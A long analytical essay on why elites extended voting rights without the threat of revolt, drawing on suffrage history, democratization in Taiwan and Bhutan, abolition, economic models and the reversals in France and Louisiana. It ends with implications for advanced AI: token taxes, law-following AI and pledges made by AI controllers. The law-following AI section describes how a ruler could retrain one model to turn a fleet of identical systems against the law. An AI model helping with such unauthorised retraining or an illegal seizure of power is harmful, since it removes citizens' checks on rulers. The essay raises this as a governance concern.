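The suffragettes' campaign of arson and bombing peaked in 1913 and 1914, when Parliament gave them nothing. Pankhurst called it off at the start of the First World War, more than three years before the reform became law. MPs may still have feared that it would resume. In History Revealed's *How the battle for female suffrage in Britain was won*, the historian June Purvis calls this fear a significant factor. She may be right, since no government can have wanted to force-feed women in prison again, but ministers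 who feared more arson were not expecting a revolution.

Fear of a socialist revolution may also have played a part. According to The Gazette's *Representation of the People Act 1918*, the Russian revolution, the rise of the Labour Party and the suffragettes together convinced most politicians that they had to change the voting system to avoid a socialist revolution. The dates only partly support this. In January 1917, before the Tsar fell, a conference of MPs and peers chaired by the Speaker of the House of Commons recommended votes for some women. Events in Russia may have helped the bill later, when the Commons supported it by 385 votes to 55.

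Parliament also chose an odd group of women to enfranchise if it wanted to calm revolutionaries. A woman had to be at least 30 and qualify to vote in local elections, either in her own right or through her husband. This left out most of the young women in the munitions factories. According to UK Parliament's *The Representation of the People Act 1918*, the Speaker later explained that 30 was the age that came closest to equalizing the numbers of men and women voters.

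The Act also gave the vote to all men over 21, and fear of revolution is a more plausible reason for that change. UK Parliament's *Women get the vote* describes a practical reason too. Only men who had lived in the country for the twelve months before an election could vote, which would have excluded many soldiers serving abroad. Politicians had to change the law before the next election, which gave supporters of women's suffrage an opportunity.

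In *Militancy shines on the big screen*, the political scientist Dawn Teele (2015) gives credit for women's suffrage to the non-militant suffragists, who outnumbered the suffragettes by about ten to one. By 1912 the suffragists were tired of holding rallies and seeing the government ignore their bills. One of their leaders, Catherine Marshall, made a bargain with the Labour Party. Labour adopted women's suffrage as a policy, and the suffragists gave it money and campaign workers to fight the Liberals in by-elections. Labour was too small to deliver the vote at the time, but the war brought it into a coalition government. Arthur Henderson, who had helped design the bargain, became the first Labour member of a cabinet and threatened to resign if electoral reform left women out.

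Teele doubts that Parliament gave women the vote to reward their war work. British women had made the same argument after the Boer War, and French women made it after the First World War. Neither group won the vote as a result, while women in several neutral countries did get it. Her account still leaves room for changing values. Several private members' bills for women's suffrage had passed the Commons before 1914, so many MPs were already persuaded, but the government had no reason to act.

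The reform of 1928 is harder to attribute to fear of any kind. Militancy had ended fourteen years earlier, the General Strike of 1926 had failed, and a Conservative government introduced the bill. But millions of women could already vote, and a party that opposed equal voting rights risked losing their votes. The historian Mari Takayanagi points out in *Representation of the People Act 1918* that the first reform had allowed women to put pressure on their MPs as constituents.

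Electoral pressure of this kind was common elsewhere. Teele's *Women & the Vote* (2020) summarises her book *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which covers women's suffrage around the world. About 15 percent of countries gave the vote to men and women at the same time, and in 28 percent a colonial power or an occupying army imposed women's suffrage. In 44 percent, some men had the vote first and then had to decide whether to share it. Another 14 percent followed a mixed path, often after a dictatorship.

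Teele argues that where men already had the vote, politicians extended it to women when they faced serious competition and believed women would support them. This explains why some politicians suddenly changed their minds. The Liberals in Québec, for example, began supporting women's suffrage in 1939 because they hoped to win with women's votes. It also explains why conservatives often favoured the reform. In Chile, they believed the Catholic Church would deliver the votes of devout women. Across 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, the leaders who presided over the reform were almost evenly divided between left, centre and right.

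*Conquered or Granted?*, which contrasts votes for workers with votes for women, and Teele's work both suggest that party advantage can motivate reform, as fear of revolt did in other cases. Teele thinks the women's movement was still necessary, because it put suffrage on the agenda and showed politicians how women might vote. She admits that a few countries, including Turkey, gave women the vote without a large local movement. Turkey was a one-party state when it did so in 1934, so its rulers were not risking an election defeat.

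Votes for women may also have cost the rich more in taxes than Acemoglu and Robinson assume. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski cites other researchers who found that welfare spending rose in the United States and Switzerland when women began to vote. He adds that this does not show what the men who supported reform wanted, and that places that gave women the vote early may already have differed in other ways.

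How much power men had to give up seems to have affected when they gave women the vote. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, note that American women gained the vote without force or the threat of unrest. They find that states with relatively few women tended to grant it first. In Wyoming, which gave women the vote in 1869 while still a territory, men far outnumbered women and could not lose control of elections to them.

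Switzerland provides the clearest evidence of a change in values. Its constitution could be changed only by referendum, so the decision fell to ordinary men, who voted in secret and had no seats to protect. About two-thirds of them voted against women's suffrage in 1959, and about two-thirds voted for it in 1971. There was some outside pressure, because the government wanted to sign the European Convention on Human Rights and denying women the vote was an embarrassment. Few men can have worried about a revolt. But Swiss men had had a broad franchise since 1848, and they took 123 years to extend it to women.

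### Ruling parties that expected to win

Women's suffrage usually left the same parties competing for power, whereas a dictatorship that holds free elections risks losing power altogether. Slater and Wong (2013), in *The Strength to Concede*, argue that strength can make a ruling party more willing to take this risk, because a party confident of winning expects to stay in government. Army officers who introduce democracy, by contrast, have to leave office. Slater and Wong call a confident party's decision to democratize "conceding-to-thrive". Their main examples are Taiwan and South Korea, with Indonesia as a more controversial third.

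In an earlier essay, Slater and Wong (2012) set out three conditions. The party must be much stronger than its rivals, usually because it has run an effective state for decades and can take credit for economic growth. Growth also creates a middle class that tends to prefer a party with a record to untested reformers. The party must then receive a clear warning that its power has peaked. Finally, its leader must decide that reform is the best way to stay in office, though most of the party need not agree.

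They describe four kinds of warning. The clearest is a loss of votes in an election the party has rigged, because it shows that support has fallen despite the rigging. An economic crisis is a less clear warning, since the party can blame foreigners. Protests are most alarming when different classes join them and question the party's right to rule. The fourth is a foreign patron's threat to withdraw its support. The party is most likely to reform when it is in slow decline but would still win comfortably, helped by electoral boundaries it drew for its own benefit.

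An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose a party cares only about how long it stays in office. At the height of its power, it might face a 2 percent chance of overthrow each year and so expect to rule for about 50 more years. If it instead held free elections every four years and had a 90 percent chance of winning each one, it could expect about 36 years before its first defeat, so it would have no reason to reform.

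If the yearly risk of overthrow rises to 10 percent, the party can expect 10 more years in power as a dictatorship. With an 80 percent chance of winning each election, it can expect 16 years in power under democracy, so it should reform now. If it waits until the risk is 20 percent and its chance of winning each election is 50 percent, it can expect 5 years as a dictatorship and 4 under democracy, so it will be too late for reform to extend its time in power.

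The same calculation shows that Slater and Wong's argument still depends on danger. A party with no risk of overthrow could expect to rule forever, so elections could not extend its time in power. A party has to believe that dictatorship will eventually fail, though the danger need not be close or come from a revolution.

Taiwan fits the argument well. The Kuomintang (KMT) had ruled under martial law since 1949, and its electoral dominance began to weaken in the early 1980s. New parties were illegal, but on 28 September 1986 opposition politicians founded one at the Grand Hotel in Taipei (Chou and Nathan, 1987, *Democratizing Transition in Taiwan*). President Chiang Ching-kuo could have arrested them, but he let the party exist and lifted martial law in July 1987. Over the next decade Taiwan introduced free elections for its legislature and president. The KMT won the first direct presidential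 election, in 1996, with 54 percent of the vote, and kept the presidency until 2000.

Whether the KMT chose this freely is open to dispute. The political scientist You Ying-lung, who studied the decisions of 1984 to 1987, concludes that pressure from above and below forced the government to consider liberalization. He also credits opposition leaders with reducing the KMT's anxiety about political violence and national identity. An Inside Story review of Slater and Wong's later book accepts that the KMT did not see a revolution or a collapse coming, but also mentions growing demands from civil society and Taiwanese nationalists.

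South Korea's rulers were much less secure. In June 1987 President Chun Doo-hwan chose a former general, Roh Tae-woo, to succeed him without a direct election. Students had been protesting for years, but now office workers joined them, and the crowds in some cities reached hundreds of thousands. The government considered using the army, as it had in Kwangju in 1980, when soldiers killed hundreds of people. This time the United States advised against it, and Seoul was about to host the 1988 Olympics. On 29 June Roh accepted a direct presidential election. He won it in December with only 37 percent of the vote, because two opposition leaders split the vote against him.

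Roh may have expected his opponents to split, which would make his decision a calculated risk of the kind Slater and Wong describe. But he made it during the country's largest protests in decades. Confidence about the election can explain why the government chose reform over repression, but it had to choose that month because of the protests. South Korea is therefore weak evidence that elites reform without a threat. Indonesia is even weaker evidence, because its ruling party agreed to free elections after riots and an economic collapse had forced President Suharto to resign in 1998.

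Strength and a warning are also not enough to make a ruling party reform. In 2012 Slater and Wong thought Singapore's ruling party, which had just suffered a mild election setback, was ideally placed to concede reforms. The party won again in 2015, 2020 and 2025 without changing the political system much. Malaysia's ruling party, which in their view had missed its best opportunity in 1998, stayed in power for another twenty years and then lost it.

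### Bhutan's reluctant voters

Jigme Singye Wangchuck inherited nearly absolute power as king of Bhutan in 1972. He had no party and did not stand for election. In 1998 he handed the daily work of government to ministers elected by the National Assembly and let the Assembly remove him by a two-thirds vote. Three years later he ordered the drafting of a constitution. When he and his son took the draft around the country, many people asked them to keep things as they were. The king replied that a country should not depend on the character of whoever happened to inherit the throne. He abdicated in 2006, at 51, and the country elected its first government in March 2008.

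No movement inside Bhutan was strong enough to force democratization. In a 2011 article, Turner, Chuki and Tshering call the process "democratization by decree". The electoral commission held a practice election with invented parties because people had never voted for a party.

The king did have reasons to worry about the monarchy's future. India had annexed Sikkim, a neighbouring Buddhist kingdom, in 1975 after protests by Sikkim's ethnic Nepali majority. Nepal's monarchy faced a Maoist rebellion from 1996 and fell in 2008. Bhutan had a large Nepali-speaking minority in the south, some of whom demonstrated for political rights in 1990. The government responded with repression. Around 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, fled or were driven out, and few of them could vote in the 2008 election.

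These events make it harder to argue that Bhutan's king acted from conviction alone. A king who cares about his dynasty has to think further ahead than a politician. Even a 1 percent annual risk of revolution adds up to about 39 percent over fifty years, and a constitutional monarchy might well outlast an absolute one. The king also handed power to people he had little reason to fear. Both parties in the 2008 election were loyal to the throne, and former royal ministers led the party that won 45 of the 47 seats.

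Yet a ruler who wanted only to protect his throne could have waited. Bhutan's king first transferred power when the rebellion in Nepal was still small, and he announced elections four months before mass protests broke the Nepali king's power. Bhutan's constitution also lets parliament and a referendum remove a king, and makes him retire at 65. Bhutan's king is probably the best example of a secure ruler who gave up real power early, but he would have done much the same things whether he acted from conviction or from fear for the long term.

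### The cost of ending the slave trade

Conviction is easier to recognise when people lose a lot by acting on it. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape chose Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade as such a case. Parliament banned British ships from the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and the navy hunted foreign slave ships until the 1860s. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 of its people died in it.

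They trace the campaign to religious Dissenters and evangelicals who saw slavery as a national sin. In their account, these campaigners were moved more by a wish to rid their own society of that sin than by sympathy for Africans. Parliament acted partly to win votes. When the parties were evenly matched, a small group of determined MPs and voters could decide who governed, so ministers with no strong feelings about slavery found it worth bargaining with them.

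Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, they rose in 1791 and by 1804 had founded the independent state of Haiti. The revolt probably delayed abolition in Britain at first, because opponents of abolition blamed the reformers for encouraging revolt. Later the fear of revolt helped the reformers. Tens of thousands of enslaved people joined a rising in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and officials in London warned of more risings if Parliament did nothing. Parliament passed the Abolition Act less than two years later.

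These revolts frightened the planters and made the colonies expensive to hold, but they could not overthrow Parliament. They explain the timing of emancipation better than the naval campaign, which continued for a generation after the last slaves in the British Caribbean were freed. The planters stood to gain if their competitors in Cuba and Brazil could not buy slaves, but Parliament was not acting mainly for them, since in 1846 it voted to phase out the duties that protected their sugar. That vote is not evidence of British conscience either, because it let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves.

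The British campaign against slavery shows that an elite can make large sacrifices for moral reasons, though the sacrifice was mostly financial. Under the 1833 Act, the government paid slave owners £20 million, around 40 percent of its annual spending, but gave the slaves no compensation and no vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that such motives extended the vote to the poor. They argue that the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so it is hard to see why those ideas would have persuaded elites so much later in Sweden and Germany than in France and Britain. The timing of reform follows inequality and unrest more closely. This is a good objection to the view that ideas are enough by themselves, but it is less effective against Kaufmann and Pape, who think conviction matters when the people who hold it have votes to trade.

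### What an elite can gain from sharing

Economists have built several models in which a selfish elite shares power or rights without any threat of revolution. In Lizzeri and Persico's 2004 model, politicians compete for votes by doing favours for particular people or by providing public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. Suppose ten people can vote and the government has £100 to spend. It could spend the money on a public good worth £15 to each person, but a politician who needs six votes can beat that offer by giving six people nearly £17 each and the other four nothing. Voters then get only £10 on average, but a politician who offered the public good instead would lose.

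If another ten people get the vote, a politician needs eleven votes, and £100 divided eleven ways is only about £9 each, so he does better by offering the public good. The original ten are better off on average than when only they could vote, so they may want reform even if nobody demands it. Lizzeri and Persico point to Victorian towns, which needed sewers and clean water and spent more on public health after the suffrage reforms. The model leaves out the fear that new voters will tax the rich, which was the main objection of men like Lord Elcho. The model works best where everyone badly needs something that only the government can provide.

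Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby (2005) assume that the elite is divided. Landowners and industrialists want different economic policies, and each side can gain by giving the vote to workers whose interests match its own. For example, industrialists might enfranchise factory workers to outvote the landowners.

Acemoglu and Robinson analyse a similar possibility in which the middle class holds power only some of the time. Suppose it governs half the time and wants to tax the rich. If it gives poorer people the vote, it might govern only 30 percent of the time, but the poor, who also want to tax the rich, would govern another 40 percent. The rich would then pay taxes 70 percent of the time instead of 50. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this happened in Britain, because the middle classes, apart from a few radical MPs, showed little wish to let workers vote. The party contest of 1867 fits a theory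 of divided elites better, although the rivals were competing mainly for office.

In Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), an elite needs ordinary people to fight a foreign army, but they have little reason to risk their lives for a country whose wealth belongs to others. The elite can't credibly promise soldiers a share of that wealth after the war, just as it can't credibly promise rebels future redistribution in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In both cases, it solves this commitment problem by extending the vote.

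The evidence for this model is mixed. If it is right, reforms should come shortly before a country enlarges its army. *Conquered or Granted?* tests this using the growth of the armed forces in the following year and finds no effect. But Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform in Europe, and Basu and Boix (2022) conclude that the First World War and falling inequality were crucial to democratization in Britain. Reforms at the end of a war could have made soldiers fight harder in it only if the government had promised the reforms beforehand. Gratitude, exhaustion and fear of returning soldiers could also explain why reforms followed wars.

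In the most recent model, the elite gives up no control. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, considers a society where only the elite's property is safe. Other people have no reason to invest, because the elite will take whatever they produce. The elite could promise to spend the proceeds on public goods, but once people had invested, it would do better to steal. It solves this problem by admitting more members. Stolen goods must then be divided among more people, while a public good is worth the same to each member however many there are.

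Suppose there are 100 people, and each unit of resources spent on public goods is worth 0.05 units to each person. An elite of 10 prefers to steal from the other 90, because each member gets nine people's resources, whereas spending the same resources on public goods would give each member only 4.5 people's worth. If the elite admits ten more people, stealing from the remaining 80 gives each member four people's resources, and public goods are worth the same. The elite then has no reason to steal, so the others can safely invest. The original members are better off if this makes the others more than 2.25 times as productive, because four shares of the larger amount are then worth more than nine of the smaller.

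The elite in Langtry's model never protects everyone, because it admits only as many people as it needs to change its own incentives. It is also less willing to admit anyone when there is plenty of wealth that takes no effort to produce, since it can take that wealth for itself. His example is China after 1978, where the Communist Party let farmers keep more of what they produced and spent heavily on roads and other public goods, but never gave them a vote. China's leaders wanted growth and could get it without sharing political power.

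In each model, the elite reforms because other people can give it something that it wants and can't get as cheaply by force:

| Account | What the elite gains | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Teele | Victory over rival parties | Votes and campaign workers |
| Slater and Wong | A longer time in office | Votes and acceptance of its right to rule |
| Lizzeri and Persico | Public goods instead of favours | Enough new voters to make favours too expensive |
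| Llavador and Oxoby | Victory over a rival elite | Voters with matching economic interests |
| Ticchi and Vindigni | Victory in war | Soldiers who fight willingly |
| Langtry | A share of a richer economy | Work and investment |

Neither the king of Bhutan nor the Swiss men who voted on women's suffrage in 1971 clearly needed any of these things. The king could have kept his powers for years, and the men could have rejected women's suffrage again, as two-thirds of voters had in 1959.

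## Whether reforms last after the threat has passed

In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote, once extended, is permanent. Without that assumption, an elite could extend the vote in a crisis and take it back once the threat had passed. The risk of reversal is greatest when people are about to permanently lose the ability to revolt, because they will never again be able to punish a broken promise. They then have strong reason to demand an institution that will last without the threat of revolt.

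The elite has a reason to stall, because it need not concede anything if the talks outlast the threat. People who expect to lose their leverage therefore do better to use it early, though this helps them only if what they win is hard to take back.

### Why taking back a vote can be costly

Acemoglu and Robinson don't explain why voters become hard to exclude once they have formed parties, but there are two plausible reasons.

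One reason reforms can last after the threat has passed is that parties need votes. A politician who proposed to disenfranchise British workers after 1867 would have driven them to his rivals, and might have lost office before he could pass the law. His rivals would have defended the workers' rights even if they cared nothing for workers. Parties also have branches, newspapers and funds, which help their supporters notice an attack on their rights and organise against it.

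Reforms can also last because an elite can't disenfranchise anyone by itself. Clerks have to strike names off the register, judges have to approve, and soldiers may have to confront people who object. A clerk who expects his colleagues to follow the election law has reason to follow it too, since he could lose his job for breaking it. Such expectations can protect a right for a long time without a threat of revolt, but they can also change quickly. If the clerk comes to believe that everyone else will obey a usurper, he will obey too, to keep his job. And if the legislature takes away the vote by the proper procedure, a clerk who follows the law will help carry that out.

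### When a coup pays

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) allows for coups in which the rich elite take power back. In this model, recessions encourage coups as well as revolts. Voters can try to prevent a coup by lowering taxes during a recession, but the rich know that taxes will rise again when it ends. The poor now have the commitment problem, because they cannot make a believable promise to keep taxes low. The rich may therefore mount a coup even though it leaves the country as a whole poorer.

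How often coups overturn democracy depends on inequality. In a fairly equal society, democracy costs the rich too little to make a coup worthwhile. In a more unequal society, democracy survives, but voters have to keep taxes down during recessions to prevent a coup. In a very unequal society, even a tax of zero during a recession may not prevent one, and the country moves back and forth between democracy and elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Argentina. All men gained the vote there in 1912, coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and democracy returned in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

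In the last of these cases, a coup benefits the rich only temporarily, because the next recession brings back the threat of revolt and forces them to restore the vote. In the worked example, democracy costs each rich person 2.4 per period. If the threat returns with a probability of 0.2 per period, a coup saves each of them about 8.6. They won't stage one if the disruption would cost each of them 10. But if the threat never returns, the same coup saves each of them 24, so they stage it. An end to the threat of revolt would therefore endanger old concessions as well as prevent new ones.

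### Keeping the vote but losing its benefits

An elite may be able to undo reforms without a coup. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) describe an elite that responds to losing de jure power by building up de facto power, through bribery, capturing political parties or using paramilitaries. In their model, citizens and the elite both spend resources on de facto power. Whichever side has more power overall chooses the country's economic institutions and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

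Being few helps the elite in this contest. Suppose that ten landowners employ 1,000 workers, each of whom produces 1 unit of income. In a free labour market, competition lets the workers keep all of it. If the landowners control the law, they can hold down wages by force, which wastes a tenth of what the workers could produce and leaves them with 60 percent of the rest. Each worker then loses 0.46 units and each landowner gains 36. A landowner will therefore spend a good deal to control the law, while a worker has little reason to spend anything to prevent it.

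In the model, democracy gives the citizens a fixed advantage in the contest, but the elite responds by spending more. It keeps spending until another pound would buy less than a pound's worth of influence. If money buys as much influence under democracy as before, the elite makes up the whole difference and is as likely to get its way as it was before the reform. Strengthening democracy a little can even backfire, because the elite then has more to fear from democracy surviving and spends more to end it. Democracy can become permanent, but only if its institutions are strong enough.

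The exact offset depends on convenient assumptions about what money can buy, and taxes did rise after Britain extended the vote. It is more useful to predict, less exactly, that reforms are more likely to survive in substance when the elite has less to gain from undoing them. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, for instance, that landowners would gain less from controlling the law if workers could easily move elsewhere.

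### France in 1850

France gave all men the vote after the revolution of February 1848. The constitution adopted that November declared the vote "direct and universal" and set no property qualification (excerpted in Nathan's school textbook *Les Français et le vote de 1814 à 1870*, 2016). By then the army had crushed a workers' rising in Paris. Socialists still did well in elections there in the spring of 1850, which alarmed the conservative majority in the National Assembly.

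On 31 May the Assembly, without changing the constitution, restricted the vote to men who had lived for three years in the same commune, the smallest unit of local government. According to Kartable, a French educational site, this excluded the poorest men, who often had to move to find work. About 2.8 million men lost the vote, nearly three in ten of those eligible.

Nobody fought for the excluded men. Three weeks later, Engels wrote from Paris in *Letters From France* that the law had passed "without the slightest attempt at disturbance or demonstration". He was a socialist who had hoped for a rising, so he had no reason to play down any resistance. He added that French workers again had neither votes nor muskets.

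The men who had lost the vote got it back eighteen months later from the president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte. When the Assembly refused his request to repeal the law that had disenfranchised them, he seized power and restored the vote himself. He then held a referendum on his rule, for which the authorities printed only "yes" ballots, and won 92 percent of the vote. The men had regained their de jure power because a dictator wanted their endorsement, and it gave them very little control over him.

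### Louisiana after federal protection

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Federal troops enforced Black men's rights in the South for several years after the Civil War, but in 1877 they stopped protecting Louisiana's Republican government, on which Black voters relied. White Democrats then used fraud and violence to control elections, and in 1894 Congress repealed most of the laws that had allowed federal supervision of elections. Even so, 130,344 Black voters were still registered in Louisiana in 1897, according to the Louisiana history and culture magazine 64 Parishes.

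After Republicans and the Populists, a party of discontented farmers, made a strong showing in Louisiana's 1896 election for governor, the Democrats passed new registration laws. In one year, Black registration fell to 12,902 and white registration fell from 164,088 to 74,133. The state then asked this much smaller electorate to approve a convention to write a new constitution, which it did, by 36,178 votes to 7,578.

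The convention required voters to be literate or own property. It exempted men who could have voted on 1 January 1867, before Black men in the state had the vote, and those men's sons and grandsons. In *The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder*, Medina treats the convention as an example of legislators deliberately using rules that did not mention race to exclude people because of their race. According to History Matters, a site for teachers of American history, restrictions of this kind together cut voting by Black citizens by almost two-thirds.

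The effect of voting rules depended heavily on the officials who applied them. Louisiana later adopted an "understanding clause", which let local registrars turn away applicants who failed to explain a passage of the constitution to their satisfaction. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021) found in *Suppressing Black Votes* that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes (Louisiana's counties) that used the clause, with little effect on white registration.

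Acemoglu and Robinson use the South to illustrate their 2008 model. Planters lost their slaves but kept their large estates and cheap labour, with the help of intimidation, lynching and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. The case supports their view that an elite can make up for lost de jure power. But Southern Democrats would have had less need to take the vote away if violence and fraud had made up for all the lost power. They seem to have found it difficult and risky to hold power against so many registered voters.

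In both France and Louisiana, the reversal came some time after the voters had lost the means to defend themselves, when they looked as if they might win something. A right that nobody can defend by force may survive for years while it does little harm to the interests of the powerful. Its survival in those years is weak evidence that it will last once they have more to lose from it.

The Fifteenth Amendment proved useful much later, when Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to enforce it. The act sent federal officials back into the South, and the share of eligible Black citizens registered in Louisiana rose from about 32 percent to 59 percent within about two years. The civil rights movement and the federal government supplied the power that the amendment had lacked, but the right itself was already in the Constitution.

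### Why Britain never reversed its reforms

Britain had no comparable reversals. The Reform League, whose crowds had filled Hyde Park, dissolved in 1869, but Parliament did not take back the votes it had granted two years earlier. In 1872 it strengthened them by introducing the secret ballot. After the General Strike of 1926, Parliament restricted the trade unions but not the vote.

Party competition explains much of why British workers kept the vote while Black Southerners lost it. In Britain, neither party could attack a large group of voters without helping the other. White Southern Democrats had less to fear, because few of the Black voters they disenfranchised supported them and their opponents were too weak to stop them. Beliefs about who belonged to the nation may also have mattered. *Redefining the Nation*, a comparative study of suffrage, argues that such beliefs limit how politicians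 compete, and that concern about Irish voters delayed the expansion of the British franchise for decades. If so, British workers' right to vote was safer once most politicians saw them as fellow citizens. Most white Southerners refused to see their Black neighbours that way.

In Britain, rights outlasted the agitation that won them, but workers had not lost their power for good. They could have organised again, and employers and the army still needed them. Women's suffrage is closer to a case without a threat. The suffragettes had disbanded and few people thought women could overthrow the state, yet no government tried to take back the vote women had gained in 1918. But women could still vote a government out, and most shared a home with men who could vote. There is no clear historical case of a whole population that permanently lost the ability to resist but kept its political rights.

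### Securing commitments early

If AI is going to make people's labour and consent unnecessary to their rulers, anyone who wants a political guarantee should try to get it before that happens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, apply this reasoning to taxes. They fear that governments will pay less attention to citizens once AI rather than human work drives the economy, so they want governments to tax automation before those governments "lose all incentives to do so".

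They favour a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small units of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies already charge for them. A 10 percent tax would raise 10 cents for the government on every $1 of tokens sold. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token count from outside the system. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive some.

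Taxes on tokens might solve a revenue problem, but they do little about citizens' loss of leverage. Irwin and colleagues compare the future they fear to that of states that live on oil money and can afford to neglect their people. A government that lived on taxes on tokens would be in much the same position, because its income would come from a few companies and it could stop sharing the money whenever it liked. However, the paper is wrong that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run, so people may keep their income long after losing political influence, or without ever having had any.

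In their 2001 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to be harder to sustain where taxes do little economic damage, as with income from natural resources, because voters then choose higher taxes and the rich have more to gain from a coup. If taxing AI income also does little damage, its owners will have a similar reason to resist the voters.

Shares in AI companies, like the land redistributed in South Korea and Taiwan, would be harder to take back than annual payments, so a population with little time left might prefer them. But an elite that sees such a reform coming may act first to prevent it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the prospect of radical reform may have made coups more likely in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Early action is therefore safest when a reform takes effect quickly and leaves the elite with something it would not want to risk. If an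 institution starts weak and will gain strength later, its opponents have both a reason and the time to get rid of it.

### Law-following AI

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose a different source of enforcement in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that governments should require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to refuse illegal orders. They fear that an agent could otherwise be an "AI henchman", which would break the law for its owner whenever the owner could get away with it. They are especially concerned about government, because a ruler who wants to break the law now needs help from officials and soldiers, some of whom may refuse, while obedient machines could do the same work without refusing.

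Law-following AI could, in principle, protect reforms as honest officials do. If the AI systems that ran the police, the army and the electoral register would not help cancel an election, a promise to hold one might survive even when no crowd could enforce it. These systems might also be more dependable than people in some ways. Officials may obey an illegal order because they fear losing their pensions or don't know whether their colleagues will refuse. The first reason wouldn't apply to AI systems, and the second wouldn't if they were all copies of the same model.

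This uniformity is also a weakness. A ruler who wants to turn an army against the constitution has to win over or replace many people, any of whom may reveal the plan, but might turn a fleet of identical machines by retraining one model and installing the new version everywhere. The enforcement is therefore only as reliable as the controls over who alters the model. The company that trains it, a government that controls the company, or someone who steals the model could alter it. Designers could build the systems to refuse to help with unauthorised retraining, but people with the model and enough computing power might not need the systems' help.

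Even an AI system that nobody had altered would not prevent a lawful reversal. The French Assembly passed the law of 1850 by the normal procedure, so a system that followed the law would have struck the 2.8 million names from the electoral rolls. Louisiana's voting rules are a harder case because they went against the evident purpose of the Fifteenth Amendment. A system that relied on its own reading of the amendment might have rejected them, but one that deferred to the courts would probably have enforced them, because the Supreme Court upheld similar rules in Mississippi in 1898. Letting AI systems overrule courts would create a new danger, since whoever trained the systems could decide what the constitution meant.

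Law-following AI protects a promise of reform best when several independent groups control the law and the systems. For example, a legislature, a court and two rival companies might each have to approve any change to the models that run the police. If one group controls all of these, it can change the law, the models or both, and the promise is no safer than without the AI.

### A pledge to hold a long reflection

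Suppose the people who run the leading AI projects pledged now to convene a long reflection, open to everyone, once the world was safe. Many of them might mean it, but the pledge would still be easier to break than a promise of the vote, because it would have no date. Failing to hold an election is an obvious breach, whereas they could always delay the reflection by saying that the world was not safe enough yet.

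The controllers could also keep the pledge in name but remove its substance, as legislators did in France and Louisiana. For example, requiring participants to pass a course in moral philosophy first would sound reasonable but could exclude nearly everyone, especially if the controllers marked the exams. A future reflection would also lack the defenders that a franchise has, because no party would lose votes and nobody would lose a salary if the controllers cancelled it.

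Controllers who believe in their values lose almost nothing by pledging to reconsider them one day, but they could lose a great deal when an assembly of outsiders is about to overrule them. France and Louisiana suggest that a pledge without force behind it is most likely to fail at that point. The pledge would also become less likely to survive as time passed. If the controllers had a 1 percent chance of abandoning it each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 5 percent chance of lasting three centuries.

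A better arrangement would start with MacAskill's ban on settling other star systems or locking in values, and let the controllers lift it only with the consent of a body that included outsiders. The controllers would then gain nothing by delaying the deliberation. The body could start work at once, with its own members, budget and power to refuse smaller requests. That way, some people would have a position to defend and others would be used to obeying the body's decisions. Law-following systems could help enforce the ban if no single group could retrain them.

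All of this depends on control staying divided. A group that held decisive power could accept the prohibition and later drop it, and an agreement reached while several companies and governments are still rivals would be in danger as soon as one of them pulled ahead. Even a broken pledge might help later controllers who wanted to open deliberation for their own reasons, because they could present the change as keeping an old promise, which might be easier to defend to their colleagues than a new idea.

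## Whether AI removes the threat of revolt

Ordinary people have been able to punish an elite for refusing their demands by striking, staying out of the army or disobeying its orders, and filling the streets. To do this in large numbers, they have had to organise before the authorities could stop them. The premise that advanced AI removes the threat of revolt therefore combines several forecasts, because AI would have to replace workers and soldiers, control crowds, and help the authorities stop people from organising. Machines that replace strikers can't necessarily disperse a crowd, and neither can cameras that recognise everyone in it. By October 2026, governments and companies had made much more progress towards some of these capabilities than others.

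### From industry to automation

For most of the five thousand years since the first states appeared, nearly all states were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, at about the same time as industry, and Acemoglu and Robinson's framework suggests why. Peasants can divide a landlord's estate among themselves with little loss, so landlords have good reason to fear them. A car factory is hard to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from some of what voters ask for, such as schools, because they need workers who can read. Refusing reform also became riskier, because industry brought workers together in cities, governments came to need mass armies, and a stoppage in one place could halt production in many others.

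Full automation would reverse most of this. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing, and educating the poor would not make the rich richer. If machines also did the fighting, nobody could demand rights in return for serving. The owners would also have more to lose from elections. People without investments would live on welfare payments and have good reason to vote for larger ones. Higher taxes would do less damage, since they could not discourage anyone from working, and the rich could hardly claim to have earned their wealth by their own labour. An elite would therefore have less reason to accept democracy.

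The long history of dictatorship adds little to this argument. Some trends reversed after two centuries, such as the spread of democracy in ancient Greece, but others have continued for far longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. The argument depends mainly on whether elites accepted democracy because they needed people.

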